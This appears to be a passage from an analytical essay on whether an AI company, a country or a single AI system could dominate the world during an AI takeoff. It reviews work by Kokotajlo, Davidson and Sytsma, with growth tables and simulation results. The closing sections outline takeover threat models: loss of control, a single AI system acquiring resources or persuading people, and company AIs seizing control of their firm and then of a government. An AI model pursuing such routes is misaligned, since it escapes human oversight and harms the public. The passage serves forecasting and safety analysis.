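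This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could withdraw from the economy and return able to dominate it, but it is weaker against an AI company that trades while keeping its methods secret. As Hoffman notes, if companies license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI when doing so is profitable. If they keep them private, the best project could have a large advantage even though it buys its hardware on the open market. The leading AI companies already work somewhat like this, selling access to their models but keeping the trained networks to themselves. How much their customers gain depends on competition, because a company with no close rival can charge more.

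### Whether copying would keep pace

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one actor could come to dominate the world even if takeoff lasted several years. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates the argument and explains what was wrong with it. DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

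The argument starts from the guess that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common. Nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, but rivals then had decades to copy ideas and a whole economy to copy them from. In an AI takeoff, they might have only months to copy ideas from a single company. Spying, leaks and job changes happen at a human pace, so they may not speed up as much as AI research does.

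Suppose that, in the earlier example, the follower learns everything the leader knows after a fixed delay of 0.02, much less than the 0.09 by which it trails when working alone. The ratio is then 1.2 at time 0.8 but 3.2 at time 0.9. If copying doesn't speed up as progress accelerates, it keeps the gap smaller but doesn't stop it from growing.

Kokotajlo later realised that the argument rested on a confusion between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they remain three seconds apart. But the leading company also uses discoveries made elsewhere. If it makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars forward. The distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal. In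 the table's row for 90 per cent sharing, the follower's delay falls from about 0.09 at the start to about 0.006 at time 0.9.

On this view, keeping a three-year lead throughout an AI takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo accepts that this overturns the original argument, but still thinks dominance is more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change because copying may not keep pace with innovation. Kokotajlo also suggests that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of takeoff would probably be far enough ahead to dominate.

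The share of progress that a company makes internally could rise during takeoff. If its own AI systems do most of its research and it stops publishing, 10 per cent may be much too low. But rivals with similar AI systems might quickly rediscover the same ideas, which would have much the same effect as copying them.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anybody. If AI makes each country's growth rate proportional to the size of its economy, the larger country grows faster, as in the earlier example, and its share of world output keeps rising.

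Countries that trade grow together, however, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it went its own way, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise could take the United States to around 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

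A leader with more than half of world output could in theory outgrow the rest of the world, but this can take an enormous amount of growth. The table shows how much the leader's economy would have to grow before it produced 99 per cent of world output, if the leader and the rest of the world stayed entirely separate. The middle column uses Davidson's equation, where p is 2. The last column uses a p of 1.55, which Roodman estimated from the history of world output.

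| Leader's share at the start | Growth needed if p = 2 | Growth needed if p = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2,400-fold | 86,000-fold |
| 60% | 200-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 70% | 74-fold | 220-fold |

A bare majority is therefore a weak position. A shortage of land, energy or materials could end the acceleration long before the leader dominated, and its rivals would have much longer to copy its technology. Rivals can also grow richer while being outgrown. In the first row with p = 2, the rest of the world becomes 25 times as rich while its share falls to 1 per cent.

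No country could leave the world economy without losing output. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential machines for printing them. Davidson doesn't consider this decisive, because if a split reduced everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If economies later doubled every few weeks, it could also make up the loss quickly. Or it could separate gradually, so that its output never fell.

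Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. Rivals can study a robot by taking it apart, and they can distil any AI they can use. To prevent this, the government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. The companies would resist, and many voters might object to making the country and its democratic allies poorer for the sake of dominance.

Technology might also spread because of where the factories are. Suppose American AI companies have plenty of cheap AI labour, while most of the world's workers and machines are in other countries. It may be most profitable for American AI to direct workers in, say, German factories as they build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Even if the United States kept its lead in AI, much of the new industry would be abroad. American companies could still own a lot of it, or instruct their AI not to help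 competitors, so foreign production doesn't guarantee that the gains would be widely shared.

Members of a dominant bloc might also worry that the bloc itself would split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent such a split.

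Forethought adds a separate argument about resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever could collect most of the rest would have far more energy than everybody else. Taking these resources might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output because of better technology would lose that position once progress levelled off and others caught up. But if it had meanwhile taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it would keep its lead even after others matched its technology.

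It is less clear that space could create a dominant country in the first place. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only about 60 per cent of the resources in space, unless arriving first let it take nearly all of them. Other countries would also have good reason to stop it while they still could.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc would extend its export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might make the same effort. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader's share below 90 per cent.

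### The RAND simulations

Sytsma instead tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests, but the gaps also reinforce one another. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides data to improve the AI and income to buy more hardware. The added hardware then allows still wider use.

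When hardware is plentiful, and the lead in quality would otherwise fade, the overall gap widens if:

(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (rate at which the quality lead fades) × (rate at which the lead in use fades)

For example, suppose the leads in quality and use would each fade by 20 per cent a year. If each adds 10 per cent of its own size to the other every year, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, so the gap closes. If each adds 30 per cent, the left side is 0.09 and the gap widens. The lead in quality might not fade at all, though, because better AI could help the leader to develop still better AI, which in this model is an intelligence explosion.

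Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the quality lead by itself | −0.30 to +0.50 |
| Yearly fading of the lead in use | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Yearly fading of the hardware lead | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Effect of use on quality, and of quality on use | 0 to 1 each |
| Spending on AI hardware | 0.3% to 10% of output |
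| Productivity of an AI worker compared with a person | 1 to 16 times |
| Length of the leader's initial head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

The gap closed in about 21 per cent of the simulations. In another 28 per cent it was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich within 20 years. From an equal start, that requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A longer head start made a lead this large more common. It occurred in 39 to 46 per cent of simulations with a three-month head start, depending on how quickly investment responded, and in 58 to 62 per cent with a two-year head start.

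The 51 per cent is the share of simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, not a probability, and it depends heavily on how Sytsma let the quality lead change. The change could be anything from −0.30 to +0.50 a year, with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of all simulations included an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the others. As a result, 96 per cent of the simulations that reached the gap included an explosion. If the range had ended at zero, lasting dominance on this scale would have been rare.

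The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for overall quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals have copied what they can. Much of Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument was about the last of these assumptions, and there is little evidence for any particular value. The model also assumes that copying doesn't intensify as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap might level off at a very large size.

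Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times as rich. One policy restricts the leader's advanced chips and slows its hardware growth. The other limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in simulations that would otherwise have reached one:

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
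|---|---|---|
| Restricting hardware, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Restricting hardware, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Limiting adoption, medium strength | 1% | 15% |
| Limiting adoption, strong | 1% | 19% |

In simulations with an intelligence explosion, strong hardware restrictions prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if they began early, but their effect fell quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. The evidence for this is weaker for slower kinds of dominance, where strong restrictions worked almost as well after some delay and there were only about 80 simulations.

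A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would probably struggle to restrict the leader's supply of chips, though it might manage if it or an ally controlled an essential part of the supply chain. Otherwise, the policies that work best in the model may be available mainly to the leader.

### Military force and loss of control

Davidson deliberately sets military action aside, and Sytsma's model also omits it. In Sytsma's simulations with an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop. A country that expected to fall that far behind could threaten war or sabotage data centres while it was still strong enough to do so. Nuclear weapons might also protect it from a much richer rival. But the leader could use a military advantage as soon as it had one, without first outgrowing its rivals. Economic models could therefore overstate or understate how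 hard it would be to achieve dominance.

Neither analysis covers loss of control of the AI. Sytsma's model assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. If that assumption is wrong, a country could have the world's fastest-growing economy while its government and people steadily lost influence over it. Restricting a rival's access to AI wouldn't solve this problem, and racing to stay ahead could make it worse by leaving less time for safety work.

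A leader's chance of outgrowing its rivals also depends on whether it is a country, a company or a single AI system. A country has territory, an army and the power to restrict trade, but its companies and citizens want different things. A company can coordinate more easily, so it might be better able to avoid trades that help its rivals. But it would need factories and machines as well as AI, and a government could stop it.

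Davidson estimates how fast a company would have to build this physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of it. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its machines could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. If they doubled once a year, which is closer to Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world, and now considers it somewhat more likely because a software intelligence explosion could come first and make faster doubling possible.

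A single AI system could coordinate most easily, since it could run many copies of itself with the same goals. But it would start from a worse position, because people would own its computers and could switch it off. Yudkowsky avoids much of this difficulty in his scenario by assuming the AI can improve a great deal with few outside resources. If it needs more chips, new experiments or factories, it has to earn them, take them or persuade people to provide them.

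An AI company might not have to outgrow a government to gain control of it. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of much larger ones. A company could use AI to become extremely good at lobbying and political campaigning, and so gain control of a government that has an army and a far larger economy. Kokotajlo usually imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken control of the company.
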